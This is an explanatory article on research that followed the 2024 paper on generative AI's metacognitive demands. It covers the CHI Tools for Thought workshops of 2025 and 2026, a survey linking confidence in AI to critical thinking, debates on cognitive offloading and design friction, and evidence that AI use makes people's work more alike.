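The first Tools for Thought workshop took place at CHI 2025, a year after Tankelevitch and colleagues presented *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* at the same conference. A tool for thought is a system that supports or extends people's thinking. The workshop's organisers trace the idea to computing pioneers such as Douglas Engelbart, who wrote about augmenting human intellect in 1962.

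The paper and the workshop share people and ideas. Two of the paper's seven authors, Lev Tankelevitch and Advait Sarkar, were among the workshop's eleven organisers, and most of the other organisers came from universities. "Tools for Thought" is also the name of a Microsoft Research team, whose web page lists six of the paper's authors as members, collaborators or past contributors.

The workshop proposal, *Tools for Thought* (2025), by Tankelevitch, Glassman and colleagues, cites the paper for three points: generative AI shifts people's effort towards framing tasks and assessing output, systems can prompt users to reflect on their own thinking, and designers could do more to support critical thinking at work. The paper is the only source cited for the second point and one of several for the others. The organisers justify the workshop by saying that people are adopting generative AI quickly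 and nobody knows enough about how it affects their thinking. They don't say that the paper led to the workshop.

### A survey of knowledge workers

Three of the paper's authors also worked on *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, CHI 2025), a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, provided 936 usable examples of work tasks. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output.

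Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. The odds of reporting this were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale, other factors being equal. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output. The two results for self-confidence are much less certain (p = .026 and p = .046) than the result for confidence in AI (p < .001).

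In Lee and colleagues' survey, people with more self-confidence reported more critical thinking. This seems to conflict with part of the 2024 paper, which warns that people with inflated confidence will check less. Both could be true, because confidence in one's ability to do a task often comes from real knowledge, which makes mistakes easier to spot, while confidence that comes from reading a fluent answer doesn't help people spot them. Lee and colleagues did not measure how good people were at their tasks, so they can't separate the two kinds of confidence.

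They also don't claim that confidence caused the differences in critical thinking. The cause could run the other way, since someone who never checks a chatbot's answers will find few mistakes and may trust it more. The sample was young (72% were under 35), and some participants confused finding a task easier with finding critical thinking easier.

Goals are central to the 2024 paper, but only six survey participants described forming a goal as part of their critical thinking, while 125 described checking output against objective criteria. People may rarely stop to work out what they want, or they may do it without noticing, and a survey can't show which.

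### The 2025 workshop

The workshop took place in Yokohama, Japan, on 26 April 2025. The organisers had planned for 30 people, but 56 took part, from fields including computer science, cognitive science, design and education. The organisers accepted 34 papers and portfolios from more than 70 submissions.

The workshop's organisers wanted to connect research on how AI affects thought with the design of tools that protect and augment it. Protecting thought means keeping people from losing abilities they already have, and augmenting it means helping them think better than they could alone. The organisers took AI tutoring as their model, where researchers study how existing systems affect learning, use teaching principles to design better ones, and compare the results.

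Ten of the organisers later published a synthesis of the workshop, *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur et al., 2025). They draw on the 2024 paper most directly when they ask whether delegating well to AI is a new kind of expertise. It would differ from knowing a subject, since an excellent accountant can be bad at explaining a task to someone else. Their example is AI-assisted programming, where success depends partly on breaking down the task and evaluating the result. They also list theories of metacognition, the 2024 paper's main approach, among the many theories researchers have used to study AI and thought, including theories of reflection, creativity and intuition. They leave open whether the field needs new theories.

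The synthesis also covers subjects well beyond the difficulty one person has prompting and checking a system, including learning. It describes a study by Bo and colleagues of students who used AI to debug code. Those who already understood the problem asked specific, planned questions and did better. The others asked open-ended questions and followed the AI into unproductive approaches, so the students most likely to rely on AI may benefit least from it.

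Peter Dalsgaard, who discussed creativity, warned that polished AI output can tempt designers to adjust details before they have understood the problem, though he also thinks AI can help them explore it. Markus Langer discussed motivation and argued that people need to do some of the work of acquiring and judging knowledge themselves, because doing so gives them a sense of competence and autonomy.

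Other submissions concerned emotion and group work. Joanne Leong described private augmented-reality filters that can reduce a nervous speaker's anxiety by changing how the audience looks to them, without asking them to reflect on anything. Johnson and Rick suggested that groups may rely on AI less blindly than individuals do, because members share the job of questioning it. The organisers add that a group could also make things worse if everyone assumes someone else has checked.

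### Is cognitive offloading lazy?

Some researchers describe people's reduced effort with AI as "metacognitive laziness". In the synthesis, Tankelevitch and colleagues ask when reduced effort is a sensible reallocation. They suggest looking at whole workflows, because handing over one task may free time for another. A programmer might let AI write routine code and spend the time saved on the program's design. The order of tasks also matters, because using AI too early when generating ideas can fix people's attention on its suggestions.

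The 2024 paper's account of automation strategies helps explain when offloading work to AI is sensible. It is sensible if people have a realistic view of what they and the AI can each do, and a problem if they have stopped paying attention. The two cases can look identical in a record of one task, so researchers would have to find out why people handed the work over and what they did with the time they saved.

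In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 55 participants said they had not thought critically because a task was trivial. Each such decision may be reasonable, but people who check only their most important work could lose the practice they need to check it well. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether participants' skills had declined.

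### When does friction help?

In one workshop submission, Manni Cheung proposed adding friction through an "artificially ignorant" AI that offers conflicting perspectives and draws attention to uncertainty. Ayyappan and Joyner instead let students choose between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question". The organisers question whether reflection has to be difficult to be worthwhile, and ask how a tool could persuade busy workers that the extra effort will be worth it.

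Too much support carries a different risk, because a system that structures every step may take over the thinking it was meant to help. The 2024 paper proposes reducing metacognitive demand, and Zindulka and colleagues argue that editing text by selecting and moving it on screen is easier than typing prompts. But typing a prompt can also help people work out what they want, so they could lose a useful occasion to think if they no longer need to do it.

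The right amount of support depends on its purpose. Teachers can decide what a student should eventually do alone and withdraw help accordingly, but workplaces seldom set such goals. The planning panels that Kewenig and colleagues later tested made people's first briefs slightly better but slower to write. An employer who only wants the brief may decide that the improvement isn't worth the extra time, but one who wants staff to get better at planning may accept the delay.

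### Can people report their own reflection?

Researchers often study critical thinking by asking people whether they did any. To answer accurately, people need insight into their own thinking, which the 2024 paper suggests many users lack. They may also mean something different by "critical thinking" than researchers do. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by giving participants examples and asking about actions that show critical thinking, since the thinking itself is hard to observe. They still had to rely on what participants noticed and remembered.

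One alternative is to study people's prompts, which can show whether they split up a task or explored several options. Holstein and colleagues proposed a way to classify prompts this way automatically. But prompts don't show what people think before they type. Lee and colleagues point out that finished work has the same limitation, because a person who leaves AI output unedited may have considered it carefully and decided it was good enough.

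The problem is smaller for some of the abilities in the 2024 paper than for others. Confidence ratings are also self-reports, but when questions have right answers, researchers can compare the ratings with people's accuracy to calculate calibration and resolution. Self-awareness about goals can't be checked against a right answer. Most office work doesn't have one either, so even confidence is hard to assess in the settings most relevant to the paper.

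### Individual gains and collective losses

The 2024 paper is mainly about how well one person works with AI. If a thousand students use the same chatbot to improve their university applications, each application may get better while the applications become more alike.

Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, builds on the 2024 paper to explain this pattern. Mikeda argues that routine AI use redistributes metacognitive effort, as people get better at the parts of metacognition that current tools reward and neglect the rest.

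| Ability | What it involves | Suggested effect of routine AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Intent formation | Settling goals before starting | Often bypassed |
| Exploratory planning | Considering several directions | Reduced |
| Partner modelling | Predicting what the AI will do | Strengthened |
| Surface control | Editing and regenerating output | Strengthened |
| Originality evaluation | Judging whether others would produce the same thing | Poorly supported |
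| Reflective integration | Learning from the work afterwards | Often skipped |

People who start with a vague goal and accept the first good suggestion will tend to end up with similar results. Each result is good, so no one has much reason to change their approach, although everyone loses some variety.

The evidence for the loss of variety comes from other researchers. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but that the stories resembled each other more. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that ideas people generated with ChatGPT were also more alike. A third study that Mikeda cites compared essays by people with essays by GPT-4, so it is better evidence about the model than about people who use it.

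The proposed explanation is much less secure, and Mikeda presents it as a framework that still needs testing. Mikeda relies on evidence that some abilities grow with AI use to show that effort is redistributed and not just reduced. But one of the main studies cited found that people who were better at understanding others' minds worked better with AI, which doesn't show that using AI improved that ability.

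Another, simpler explanation is that models tend to give similar answers to similar requests, and each user sees only their own. Mikeda accepts that the answers are similar but argues that this can't explain why people fail to notice and compensate. But however well people monitor their own thinking, they may not notice because they have nothing to compare their work with. One of Mikeda's design ideas, an indicator of how a piece of work compares with typical AI output, would help under either explanation.

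This matters for the 2024 paper because better metacognition might not solve the problem. A student could know exactly what they want, check the result carefully, and still submit an application much like everyone else's.

### The 2026 workshop and the special issue

A second workshop took place in Barcelona on 16 April 2026. Its sixteen organisers included Tankelevitch, Sarkar and Sean Rintel, another of the 2024 paper's authors. In the proposal, also called *Tools for Thought* (2026), Zhang, von Felten and colleagues describe a move from mapping the field to developing frameworks, design principles and tools. They replaced the first workshop's day of talks and discussion with three hours of small-group work, in which each group was to produce an output such as a mock-up or a study plan.

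The workshop had three themes. The first was strategies for designing and using AI as a tool for thought. The second was how to define and measure good outcomes, which could include finished work, a clearer understanding of a problem, or the notes and diagrams people make along the way. The third was adoption, because people often resist tools that slow them down. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which 96% of senior executives expected AI to raise productivity, so executives may be reluctant to adopt a tool that is meant to improve thinking but slows work down.

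Their proposal cites the 2025 synthesis and the survey by Lee and colleagues, but not the 2024 paper. Still, five of the 32 accepted submissions listed on the CHI workshop's website have "metacognition" or "metacognitive" in their titles. One of the five, by Fernandes and colleagues, is about how reading a model's written reasoning affects users' metacognition. Another submission examines how closely software engineers follow the work of AI coding agents.

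The first workshop also led to a special issue of the journal *Human-Computer Interaction*, with Rintel as one of four editors. In their call for papers, *HCI Special Issue on Generative AI in Tools for Thought*, the editors invited studies of creativity, learning and dependence on AI, and asked how researchers could measure whether skills people practise with AI carry over to work they do without it. They planned to publish the issue in about September 2026.
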